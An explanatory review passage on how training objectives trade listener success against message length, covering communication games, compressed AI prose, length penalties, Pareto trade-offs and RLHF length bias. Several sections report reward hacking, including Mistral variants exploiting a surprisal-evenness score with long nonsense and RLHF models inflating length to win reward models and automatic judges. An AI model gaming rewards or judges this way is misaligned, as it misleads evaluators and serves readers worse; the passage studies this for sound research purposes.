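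The second version used the surprisal that the listener model assigned to the text. The speaker's own surprisal would also be a plausible cost, but training could have lowered it by teaching the speaker to assign higher probability to its own odd phrases, without making them any easier for a listener.

Stöpler and colleagues first tested whether the listener needed grammatical text at all, by damaging the passages before it answered questions. Deleting longer stretches or scrambling the words within sentences gradually reduced its accuracy. Removing all the stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") reduced it only slightly. They took these drops in accuracy as a sign that a speaker still has some reason to write grammatically. The reason is weak, because a speaker with a length penalty can save many tokens by dropping stop words, with little loss in answer quality.

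The game did not teach language to a speaker that had seen only 70 million tokens of text. In four runs, answer quality never rose and the output turned into nonsense. The main experiment therefore started from the published T5 model and used five values of λ (0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1), with three runs for each.

With λ at zero, the summaries grew from about 50% of the passage's length to over 70%. Listeners answered better, but only because the speaker was getting closer to copying the passage. No model in the main experiment copied a whole passage, though one did in a preliminary run.

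As λ rose, the summaries became shorter and the answers worse. Answer quality ended below its starting level at λ = 0.5 and above with the length penalty, but only at 0.9 and above with the surprisal penalty. The true thresholds could lie anywhere between the values tested, which for length means between 0.1 and 0.5. Results at λ = 1 can't be used to judge either measure, because the score then ignores the answer completely.

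As the length penalty increased, the summaries became more telegraphic, with fewer function words (such as articles and prepositions) and more content in each sentence. Their surprisal also rose, meaning the shorter text was harder to predict. The surprisal penalty had much less effect on style. Dropping "the" removes an easily predicted token, which saves little surprisal and can make the next word harder to predict.

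One passage described NASA's photographs of the Apollo landing sites. With a length penalty at λ = 0.5, the entire summary was "(31 mi) above the Moon." With a surprisal penalty of the same weight, the speaker wrote three sentences but stated that the flags from Apollo 11 were still standing. According to the passage, the Apollo 11 flag was the one that had blown over. One of the unpenalized summaries contained the same error, so the surprisal penalty did not cause it.

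Grammar did not improve under any setting. Stöpler and colleagues counted errors with an automatic checker and tested whether the speaker gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. The length penalty lowered the speaker's score on the second test. Because the speaker scored close to chance on that test before training and trained for only 240 steps, the experiment shows more about how the penalties change style than about whether communication can teach grammar.

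### Complaints about compressed AI prose

In 2026, users complained about a similar style in much stronger models. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes "Claudish", a nickname for the English that Anthropic's Claude and other coding agents tend to write. Claudish packs complicated relationships into short statements, using technical expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at Waterloo, built a Claudish translator that has had over a million views on X.

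Deng says that people who learn the style can follow an agent's output immediately instead of asking it to explain itself, and admits to now calling things "byte-identical". This fits the idea that the effort a message takes depends on the reader. A phrase that makes a newcomer stop takes a regular user very little effort, so a single estimate for both would be wrong for at least one of them.

*Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that users of Claude Opus 5 were concerned about its communication and that its successor, released in September 2026, communicates better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) makes a similar claim about a smaller model.

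Clark and colleagues measured the style. They chose constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading, most of which also save words:

| Construction | Example | Longer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | the book the professor wrote | the book that the professor wrote |
| Verb made from a noun | calendar it | put it in the calendar |
| Inanimate subject with a verb that normally describes people or animals | where this asymmetry bites | where this asymmetry causes a problem |
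| Three or more nouns in a row | horror movie soundtrack generator | generator of soundtracks for horror movies |

Stacked nouns can mislead readers about how the words fit together, as in the headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim". Clark and colleagues also measured the distance between words that depend on each other, which strains memory as it grows. They gauged unusual wording by how often the text contained pairs of adjacent words that never occurred in a large reference collection, and by how unpredictable each word was to a simple model based only on the two preceding words.

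They collected text from 14 models. Nine were recent: four Claude models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the open models GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families. The text came from three settings:

- **Chat:** 120 conversations on ten everyday topics, such as renting a home or getting a dog, with another language model playing the user.
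- **Coding:** 45 sessions in which a recent model looked for bugs in a real program and discussed them with a simulated owner.
- **Essays:** 980 essays on seven school assignments, compared with 2,934 highly graded essays by American students on the same assignments.

All nine recent models used more unusual wording than the human writers, and more inanimate subjects with verbs meant for people or animals. In conversation, most of them also had longer distances between related words, more stacked nouns, and more object relatives without "that". For unusual wording and inanimate subjects, Clark and colleagues could compare the models with people only on essays, because they had no human baseline for these measures in chat or coding. School students wrote the human essays, and their vocabulary may be more ordinary than an adult's. However, the Llama models and two of the three Olmo models were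 much closer to the students on these measures, so machine-written school essays don't always show this gap.

A difference from human writing might also come from the models' subject matter rather than their phrasing. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues used a program to translate every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps roughly the same content but loses the original phrasing. If a construction becomes rarer after the round trip, the model could have expressed the same thing in another way.

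Most of the constructions became rarer in the translations, especially in chat and coding. The recent models had used more unusual word pairs, verbs made from nouns and inanimate subjects. They had also used more object relatives without "that" and fewer with it, so they seemed more likely to omit the optional word. The effects were smaller in the essays. Clark and colleagues suggest that this is because long exchanges encourage compression, while an essay answers a single prompt.

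Translation programs also tend to replace unusual phrasing with common phrasing, so human writing would probably lose some of these features too. The small models are a partial check on this. Text from Llama changed little, while text from Olmo Think, a version of Olmo trained to reason before answering, changed as much as text from the recent commercial models. Within the Olmo family, the effect grew from the base model to the version trained to follow instructions to the reasoning version. All three are the same size and come from the same developer, so the increase probably comes from post-training.

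Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on difficulty in 19 of 21 comparisons. The uncertainty ranges did not overlap in eight of them, but the other differences could partly reflect chance. The results agree with Anthropic's claim that the newer model writes more clearly. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 also uses fewer tokens to finish a task, which suggests that a model can become more readable without costing more to run. Much of the saving may come from reasoning or tool use, though, rather than shorter messages.

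Clark and colleagues inferred difficulty from features that slowed readers in other experiments, with other texts. They didn't ask anyone to read the output or answer questions about it. Some of the features are only mildly difficult. Most people understand "calendar it" at once, and "the book the professor wrote" is ordinary English. The measurements support the complaint that recent models write densely, but they can't show how much understanding readers lose.

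### What a length penalty does to sentences

Clark and colleagues propose that the style comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which involves no listener. They attribute it to this type of training rather than RLHF because human raters have tended to reward longer answers. They add that limits on how much text a model can hold may also favor compact wording.

They tested part of the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The model received a structured description of an event and had to express it in one sentence. A program checked that every participant appeared in the right role. Each event allowed two correct sentences, for example "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". The reward was 1 for a correct, properly formatted sentence and 0 otherwise, minus λ for every token.

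The training items used four kinds of variation, three of which had a version that was one token shorter. The fourth, "picked up the book" and "picked the book up", was a control because both orders are the same length. Clark and colleagues tried four values of λ from 0 to 0.1, with and without a KL term, and repeated every combination three times.

Without the KL term, every positive λ had nearly the same effect. For both kinds of sentence with an optional "that", the model chose the shorter version over 98% of the time, even at λ = 0.01. With λ at zero, the three runs ended up choosing the shorter version anywhere between 0% and 100% of the time, because the reward didn't distinguish the two versions. People keep or drop "that" depending on context, such as whether it follows "confirmed" or "thinks", but the penalized model nearly always dropped it.

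The mathematics explains why such a small penalty was enough. For two correct sentences that differ by Δ tokens, the best possible policy under the KL term satisfies

ln(p_short ÷ p_long) = ln(q_short ÷ q_long) + λΔ ÷ β

where q is a sentence's probability before training, p its probability afterwards, and β the weight of the KL term. Clark and colleagues set β to 0.04. If the two versions start out equally likely and differ by one token, the formula gives the shorter one a probability of 56% at λ = 0.01, 68% at 0.03 and 92% at 0.1. As β approaches zero, the last term grows without limit, and the shorter sentence wins every time. In their experiment, the preference for the shorter version did rise more gradually with the KL term.

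The KL term also preserves the effect of context. If the starting model kept "that" more often after "confirmed" than after "thinks", the penalty would shift both preferences by the same amount, so a difference would remain.

The models also dropped "that" in some sentences that were not part of training, from phrases such as "was sure that the door was locked" and "spoke slowly so that we could follow along". Of four less similar constructions, only the choice between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house" changed, and only without the KL term. The models did not become more likely to write "to" in place of "in order to", or to avoid the passive. They already preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies" before training.

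The experiment shows that a penalty on tokens can change a model's grammar even when nobody tells it to write densely. But the experiment doesn't reproduce the prose that people complained about, which strings together technical nouns. A model that always omits "that" writes phrases like "knew the answer was wrong", which are easy to read.

The experiment also doesn't show that commercial models' writing became dense in this way. Clark and colleagues could not observe how companies train these models, and they present the link as a hypothesis. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't favor short text, so their explanation also needs some pressure toward brevity, and they can only suggest its source. Deng points to a different cause, which is that Claude can draw on precise terms from many technical fields at once, while its readers usually know the vocabulary of only a few.

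### Rewarding an even flow of information

One possible remedy is to reward evenness directly. Li and Xu trained models on preference pairs, using a score based on the surprisal of each token. Their first score followed the original theory, which favors text that is even throughout, but training with it lowered the model's win rate. On a set of general questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 46% of comparisons with GPT-4 before the extra training and only 21% after it. Another language model judged the comparisons, with a correction for length.

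The new score uses a different assumption and rewards a response whose density varies widely overall but changes smoothly from word to word. The local part measures how far each token's surprisal is from the average of its two neighbors. A steady climb from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 has no penalty, while a single spike has a large one.

With this score, the model won 63% of the comparisons, against 61% for the researchers' reproduction of SimPO, an established method. With GPT-4 as the judge instead, SimPO led 52% to 49%. These gaps are close to the random variation of about 2.5 points that Li and Xu observed, so the two methods performed about equally well.

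When the score used only the overall variation in surprisal, versions of Mistral-7B, a small language model, learned to exploit it through length. The version trained for even text averaged 7,221 tokens per answer, and the version trained for uneven text averaged 812. Li and Xu explain that long stretches of nonsense can make a text's surprisal more even. A measure of reading effort that ignores length therefore needs a separate limit on length.

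They also tested the optional "that" on sentences from recorded telephone conversations. For each sentence, they calculated whether including "that" would smooth out the changes in surprisal, then checked whether the model was more likely to include or omit it. Their method matched the calculation on 1,021 sentences, compared with 960 for SimPO and 843 for the baseline model.

That is an improvement, but even the best model's choices differed from the calculated ones in 78% of the 4,748 cases. Nearly all the differences came from favoring "that" where it was redundant according to the formula, which is the opposite of what Clark and colleagues observed in recent models. Because the calculation used each model's own probabilities, it tests whether a model's choices follow the theory, not whether they match the preferences of the people on the telephone.

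Li and Xu did not use human readers either. Their models predate the complaints about compressed prose, so nobody yet knows whether the method would make a dense model's writing easier to follow.

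## Combining success and cost in one objective

Developers need a rule for combining a measure of listener success with a measure of cost. A weighted sum subtracts a penalty for every word from the success score. A constraint sets a requirement for one measure, such as a minimum success rate, and optimizes the other. An ordering ranks messages by success and uses length only to break ties. These rules can favor different messages when a shorter message is less likely to work.

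### Four descriptions of one target

Suppose a speaker model writes four descriptions of the same target, and a listener model tries to pick the target from each:

| Description | Words | Understood? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | yes |
| B | 7 | yes |
| C | 4 | no |
| D | 7 | no |

The weighted sum is

utility = success − λ × words

where success is 1 if the listener understood and 0 if not. A scores 1 − 12λ, B scores 1 − 7λ, C scores −4λ and D scores −7λ. B beats A and D at any positive λ. C is three words shorter than B, so B beats C only while 3λ is less than 1, which means that λ must be below 1/3. Above that value, the best score goes to a description that the listener misunderstood.

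| λ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.65 | −0.2 | −0.35 |
| 0.2 | −1.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| 0.4 | −3.8 | −1.8 | −1.6 | −2.8 |

Even when λ is below 1/3, training can favor a description that the listener did not understand. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning used in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. At λ = 0.2 the average of the four scores is −1, so training would make C more likely and A less likely, although the listener understood A and not C. For these four descriptions, C scores above the average whenever λ is greater than 1/7.

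Vaduguru and colleagues avoid λ by using an ordering, in which the shortest description that the listener understood beats every longer or misunderstood one. They also tried pairs based on success alone and on cost alone. For the four descriptions, the three rules give these preference pairs:

| Rule | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Success, then brevity | B over A, B over C, B over D |
| Success alone | A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D |
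| Cost alone | C over A, C over B, C over D, B over A, D over A |

Ranking by success alone does not separate A from B. The preferred descriptions average 9.5 words and the rejected ones average 5.5, so training on success alone would probably make the speaker write more in this example. Ranking by cost alone puts C first and even puts D above A.

If the listener understands none of the descriptions of a target, the ordering gives no training pairs. Vaduguru and colleagues sampled four descriptions for each target. If each had a 30% chance of being understood, about a quarter of the targets would produce no training data, and those would tend to be the hardest.

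A strict ordering ranks descriptions by success rate first and uses length only to break ties, so it ranks a 40-word description that works for 99 listeners in 100 above a four-word description that works for 98. In practice, the result depends on how finely the developer measures success. The listener model of Vaduguru and colleagues picks the image to which it assigns the highest probability. A description that makes the target 51% likely therefore counts as understood, just like one that makes it 99% likely, and the rule selects whichever is shorter.

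Some rewards fall between an ordering and a weighted sum. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives a formula from Arora and Zanette that charges for length only when the answer is correct:

reward = 1 − λ × f(length) if correct, and 0 if wrong

Here f rises from 0 to 1 as an answer becomes longer than the usual correct answer to the same question. If λ is no greater than 1, a correct answer of any length scores above a wrong one. The simpler version in *Think Dense, Not Long*, which subtracts a fixed amount per token, doesn't guarantee this.

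For the four descriptions, the average length of the understood ones is 9.5 words with a standard deviation of 2.5, which makes f about 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. At λ = 0.5, A scores 0.63, B scores 0.87, and C and D score zero. This ranking is the same as under the ordering, but the reward still trades success for brevity on average. If f stayed at these values, a short description that was understood 80% of the time would average 0.69, more than the 0.63 for a long one that was always understood.

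### Setting a requirement

A constraint can take either of two forms:

- minimize the average number of words, subject to a success rate of at least s
- maximize the success rate, subject to an average of at most B words

Requiring success selects B from the four descriptions. A limit of seven words also selects B, a limit of five allows only C, and a limit of three rules out all four. If the limit applies to the average over many targets, the speaker can use 12 words on a hard target and four on an easy one. Developers may also find a success requirement easier to choose than λ, since "nine listeners in ten" is easier to interpret than "0.013 per word".

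The usual way to solve such a problem turns the requirement back into a penalty. With a word budget, the speaker tries to maximize

success − λ × (words − B)

Since λ × B is the same for every message, the speaker's objective is again the weighted sum. But λ, called the constraint's multiplier, now changes during training. It rises while the messages are over budget and falls while they are under, but never below zero. If training settles, λ is how much one more word of budget would increase success. If the budget is large enough that another word wouldn't help, λ falls to zero.

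With a required success rate, the speaker instead minimizes

words + μ × (s − success)

where the multiplier μ is the number of words that one unit of success is worth. Dividing by μ gives the weighted sum with λ = 1/μ.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, applied a token budget to the working that small models write before answering math problems. After each batch of problems, they updated λ by

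λ ← λ + η × (average tokens ÷ B − 1)

where η is a small step size. When they charged for every token, the model's output collapsed early in training into extremely short, useless answers. They therefore charged only for tokens above the budget:

score = correctness − λ × max((tokens − B) ÷ B, 0)

They also capped λ to prevent the problem that C poses for the weighted sum. A wrong answer within the budget scores zero, so a correct answer of any permitted length must score more than zero. This holds if λ is less than B ÷ (L − B), where L is the maximum length. With a budget of five words and a maximum of 12, λ would have to be less than 5/7 for the 12-word A to outscore C.

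Different budgets gave different balances between length and accuracy on four math tests:

| Budget in training | Average tokens on the tests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 5,176 | 51.1% |
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 50.3% |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 49.1% |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 48.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 47.1% |

The first budget halved the length of answers and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Tighter budgets brought smaller further cuts in length and larger losses in accuracy. Average answer lengths in the tests exceeded the budgets, perhaps because training cut answers off at 4,000 tokens and the tests allowed 32,000. Liu and colleagues also note, as a limitation, that a single average budget may not suit every question.

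Gao and colleagues used the other form, minimizing tokens while keeping the success rate on each question at 80% or more. They judged a gradually changing multiplier too slow and too sensitive to its settings, so they replaced it with a switch. If the model's previous attempts at a question reached 80%, its token limit for that question fell by the difference in length between the longest correct answer and the median one. Otherwise, the limit went back to the maximum. Across five tests, output fell by 65% and accuracy rose by 15%.

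### The trade-off curve

If shortening a model's output can also make it more accurate, the model was using its words inefficiently. Engineers, who often trade one quality against another, such as a bridge's weight against its stiffness, have a precise definition of efficiency. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, call a design efficient if no other design is better in one respect and at least as good in the rest. The efficient designs form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front.

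Speakers can be plotted the same way, by success rate and message length. The image-and-text model that Wright and Suhr started from used 15.4 words and had 75.2% success. It was not on the curve, because training it with a listener model that estimates where a person would look raised success to 80.0% and cut length to 4.0 words. Training with other listeners raised success to as much as 86%, with descriptions of up to 24.4 words. If one speaker produced both figures, it used 20.4 more words than the 4.0-word speaker for six more percentage points of success, and a weighted sum would favor it only if λ were below about 0.003.

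A speaker already on the curve can become briefer only by giving up some success. *DLER* (2025) compared several length penalties for mathematical reasoning under the same improved training method. The choice of penalty moved models along the curve but not beyond it. Cutting answers off at a length limit did about as well as the more complicated penalties.

The methods differ in which points on the curve they can reach. Suppose a speaker has three possible descriptions:

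| Description | Words | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.60 |
| Long | 8 | 0.95 |

The short, medium and long descriptions are all efficient, because each added word increases success. But maximizing a weighted sum never selects the medium one, because it beats the short one only if λ is below 0.067 and the long one only if λ is above 0.117. De Weer and colleagues give the general result that maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights always produces an efficient point. It is guaranteed to find every efficient point only if the curve has no inward bend like the one at the medium description.

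A constraint can select any efficient point. Requiring a success rate of 0.6, or allowing at most five words, selects the medium description. But a constraint may be impossible to meet, as a success rate of 0.97 would be here, or too loose to have any effect, as a limit of ten words would be. Ranking descriptions by success rate always selects the long one, at the far end of the curve.

De Weer and colleagues prefer the Pascoletti-Serafini method, which avoids impossible requirements by loosening the demands for success and brevity together. For the three descriptions, the speaker could start by requiring certain success in zero words, and at each step allow one more word and eight more percentage points of failure. The medium description qualifies first, after five steps, while the short one would need 7.5 and the long one eight.

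A speaker that chooses at random between the short and long descriptions, using each equally often, averages five words and a success rate of 0.675, which beats the medium description. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) justifies weighted sums with a result that the inward bends disappear if a system may follow any stationary policy, meaning any rule, including a random one, that depends only on the current situation. Language models normally choose words at random, so the same argument applies to their averages. However, a reader who gets the short description still has only a 40% chance of understanding it.

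Mixing also makes the weighted sum sensitive to λ. At λ = 0.092, the short description, the long one and every mixture of the two score almost the same. At a slightly lower λ, always using the long description scores best, and at a slightly higher λ, always using the short one does.

### Autocomplete as a communication game

Lee, Hashimoto and Liang ran into this kind of sensitivity when they designed a system that completes sentences from keywords. In *Learning Autocomplete Systems as a Communication Game* (2019), a user who wants to write "I will be 10 minutes late" types "10 minutes late", and the system fills in the rest. The user is the speaker and the system is the listener.

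Lee and colleagues had no examples of keywords that people would type, so they trained two models together. One selected keywords from a sentence, and the other tried to reconstruct the sentence from them. The keywords had to be words from the sentence in their original order, to keep the models from developing a private code.

They began with a weighted sum:

minimize (number of keywords) + μ × (surprisal of the correct sentence, given the keywords)

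The result was highly unstable. With μ at 4.2 or below, or at 4.4 or above, the models learned to keep every word or none. The useful values of the cost weight λ = 1/μ therefore all lay between about 0.227 and 0.238. Lee and colleagues report this as an observation. A nearly straight trade-off curve would explain it, because almost every point on it becomes best at about the same λ.

They replaced the weighted sum with a constraint that minimized the number of keywords while keeping the average surprisal below a limit ε, and they let μ adjust during training. The speaker model kept most words at first, to meet the limit, and then gradually learned to drop the uninformative ones. Evenly spaced values of ε now gave fairly evenly spaced results:

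| Limit ε | Words kept | Sentences reconstructed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 34% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 24% |

The training data was 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, and the test data was 10,000 others. At every level of accuracy, the constraint needed fewer keywords than the weighted sum. When both kept about 53% of the words, the constraint was 11.7% more accurate. It was also more accurate than keeping words at random, by 52% when both kept about 77% of the words. The trained speaker kept 40% of nouns but only 4% of words like "the" and "this".

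A listener trained on very sparse keywords was also useful for fuller ones. The listener trained with ε = 0.8 reconstructed 38% of sentences from the keywords of the ε = 0.2 speaker, compared with 24% for the listener trained with that speaker. Training on terse messages apparently made it better at inferring missing words in general.

One hundred people then tried the system. Typing keywords took them 3.86 seconds on average, about a third less than the 5.76 seconds for full sentences. The system's top suggestion matched the exact wording only 18% of the time, but users judged that it had the right meaning 81% of the time, and that one of the top three did 90% of the time. The times cover typing but not the user's effort in checking the suggestions.

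Vaduguru and colleagues cite this work as a reason for using preference pairs. A single score would have meant searching through many possible formulas, some of them hard to optimize.

### Why success alone doesn't make messages short

Experiments with artificial languages suggest that a developer can't avoid the problem by rewarding success alone and letting the speaker find a sensible length. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks that began with no language. The speaker saw one of 1,000 inputs and sent up to 30 symbols, and the listener had to name the input. As with words in human languages, some inputs came up far more often than others. The most common input appeared 13% of the time, a thousand times as often as the rarest.

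The networks learned to communicate almost perfectly, but with very long messages. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, their messages averaged 29.4 symbols, while the best possible code would have averaged 2.3. The most common inputs had the longest messages, whereas frequent words in human languages tend to be short. English words average 3.7 letters when weighted by frequency.

Chaabouni and colleagues attributed the long messages to the listener. Speakers had no preference for long messages before training, but untrained listeners produced more distinct internal responses to trained speakers' long messages than to short ones. Long messages were therefore easier for the listener to tell apart, and nothing penalized the speaker for sending them.

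Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, explain the result mathematically. Rewarding success alone amounts to assuming that all possible messages are equally likely before the speaker chooses one. With 40 symbols, one of which marks the end of a message, there are 39 times as many messages of each length as of the length before, so about 97% of all possible messages have the maximum length. Subtracting λ for each symbol amounts to assuming that each additional symbol divides a message's probability by e^λ.

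Chaabouni and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.5 per symbol cut the average message length to 7.2 symbols and gave the most common inputs the shortest messages. Stronger penalties made training fail more often. In one setting, a penalty of 1 produced a nearly optimal code, and with higher penalties the networks never learned to communicate.

*LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux, 2020) improved on this by introducing the penalty late. It sets λ to the accuracy raised to the 45th power, divided by 10, so λ is below 0.001 at 90% accuracy and about 0.06 at 99%. The networks can therefore explore long messages until they communicate well, and only then face pressure to shorten them.

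The late penalty failed on its own because the speakers put nearly all the useful information in the last few symbols. Shortening a message removed information the listener needed, so accuracy fell and the penalty switched off again. Rita and colleagues also trained the listener to guess after every symbol, which moved the information to the front. With both changes, the average message length over all 1,000 inputs fell from 29.6 symbols to 5.5, about the same as for words in the four human languages they compared. Without the penalty, guessing after every symbol reduced the average only to about 20.

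Ueda and Taniguchi suggest replacing the fixed penalty with a learned one. Their objective is

log probability of the correct input − β × KL(speaker ‖ language model)

where the language model learns which messages are typical. It has the same form as the RLHF objective, with the language model in place of the starting model. Messages are then costly when they are surprising, not just when they are long. The resulting codes divided more naturally into word-like units.

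Today's language models start from human text, so they are unlikely to invent 30-symbol codes. The experiments are more useful for showing that an objective without a cost term can favor long messages, because these often make the listener's task easier.

### Choosing among unlimited messages

Using any of these objectives means comparing possible messages, and a program can list them all only in small scenes like the one with the three shapes. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (White, Mu and Goodman, 2020) compares two ways to avoid listing every message, both using the RSA utility with a cost of λ × length.

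Sampling and reranking is the simpler one:

1. A captioning model that sees only the target, not the other images, writes five descriptions.
2. A listener model gives the probability of the target for each description.
3. The program sends the description with the highest log probability minus cost.

The method can only send descriptions that the captioning model proposes. If each caption has a 10% chance of being both short and sufficient, a set of five will include at least one such caption about 41% of the time. White and colleagues found that taking more samples helped little.

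The other way is to train the speaker on the objective itself. The speaker sees all the images and writes a description, and training then adjusts it to reduce

−log L0(target | description) + λ × length

where L0 is a listener model that stays fixed. White and colleagues call this an amortized speaker because the effort of reasoning about the listener goes into training, and the speaker doesn't have to repeat it for every message. It never compares alternatives, either in training or in use. Afterwards it produced descriptions about as fast as an ordinary captioning model, and much faster than reranking.

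The tests used pictures of colored shapes and patches of color that people had described. On the color patches, listeners picked the target 67% of the time from the captioning model's descriptions and 94% from the amortized speaker's, the best result of any method. The amortized speaker also wrote more only when the target was hard to distinguish. With shapes, for example, it used longer descriptions when the listener needed both the color and the shape. The reranked descriptions varied less with what the listener needed.

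The amortized speaker's wording drifted from ordinary English because its objective had no KL term or other reward for sounding natural. Listener models trained on separate data still understood it, so the speaker had not simply learned the quirks of one listener. But no people took part as listeners, and the listener models did worse with human descriptions than with the amortized speaker's. The 94% therefore doesn't show that a person would have understood the drifted wording.

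White and colleagues also trained a speaker using only a reward of 1 when the listener picked correctly and 0 otherwise. It did no better than the captioning model on the shapes and learned nothing useful on the color patches. The amortized speaker could learn how each word changed the listener's probabilities, while the reward-trained speaker received a single number for the whole description. Both started with no knowledge of English, so the gap may be smaller for a speaker that can already write sensible descriptions before training.

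## Why chat assistants say more than is needed

The artificial languages in the last section grew long because training didn't penalize long messages. The reward in standard RLHF has no penalty for each extra word either. If raters even slightly prefer longer answers, training tends to lengthen them, with little to limit their length.

### How a slight preference grows

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced this process in a small model, Llama-7B, using three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to open questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD consists of replies that a language model wrote to be either good or bad. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs.

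The reward models favored longer answers much more strongly than these figures suggest. Among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between an answer's length and its score averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs. In most of the pairs they became confident about, the longer answer was the preferred one, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred.

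The second stage of training can then magnify whatever the reward model has learned. Reward models are usually fitted so that the odds of a rater preferring one answer equal e raised to the difference in reward. Suppose a reward model has learned nothing from WebGPT except the lean toward length:

1. A preference of 55.7% to 44.3% corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.557 ÷ 0.443), or about 0.23.
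2. Under a KL term with weight β, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.23 ÷ β).
3. Singhal and colleagues set β to 0.04, which makes the multiplier about 300.

If two answers were equally likely before training, one would be 300 times as likely as the other at the optimum, although raters had split 56 to 44 between them. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves in the same direction. Tripling β to 0.12, as Singhal and colleagues did in another run, reduces the ratio to about 7 to 1.

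To see how much of the improvement came from length, they sorted answers into bands of similar length and compared the average reward within each band before and after training. They also trained a second model with no reward model at all. Its reward depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Other language models, standing in for human raters, then compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model:

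| Data | Tokens per answer, before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate after RLHF | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, but probably not just by making answers longer. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of its comparisons, while choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL term kept the model from repeating itself, so it had to write more descriptive answers to reach its target length. Without the KL term, the win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

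Their attempts to remove the bias had mixed results. A length penalty made training fail on two of the three data sets. On the third, RLCD, it cut answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the shorter answers won only 44% of comparisons with standard RLHF. Balancing the preference pairs, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, worked well on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons with the standard version. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still had a 0.62 correlation with length after balancing.

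Later work finds the same problem in newer models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys the ways that models raise their scores without doing the task better, and describes exploiting style, above all length, as the most common. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, RLHF doubled the average response length of the small model Qwen3-8B from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Training with a reward that took length into account left the average at 1,178 and still raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8, so the improvement did not require longer responses.

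Some newer reward models are biased toward concise answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems, using solutions that a language model had rewritten to be two or three times as long. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was wordy and 50% when it was concise. The four newer models were 7 to 25 percentage points more accurate when the correct solution was concise. Either bias trains a model to adjust the length of its answers for reasons unrelated to what the reader needs.

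### Automatic judges

Developers often compare models by asking another language model to judge their answers, and such a judge can reward length too. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, has a version of GPT-4 compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

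Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred had the answers been equally long. They fitted a model of the form

log-odds of a win = quality of the model + effect of the length difference + effect of the question's difficulty

and then set the length difference to zero. The concise version now won 41.9% and the detailed one 51.6%. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers to their own prompts. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with it from 0.94 to 0.98, though a gain of that size could still be chance (p = 0.07). The models that lost the most places were open ones trained with RLHF, which suggests that some developers had been gaining rank through length.

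Studies of more recent judges disagree:

- *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that verbosity biased all five of the language models from 2026 that it tested as judges, although their old tendency to favor an answer for its position had almost vanished.
- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no verbosity bias in any of 21 judges, but cautions that it used a single rubric and one way of varying length.
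- *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that judges differ. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini 2.5 models preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version.

*Judging the Judges* also included pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off, so the longer one was more complete. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge can therefore prefer a longer answer because it is more complete, and a test that varies only length can't show whether that is the reason.

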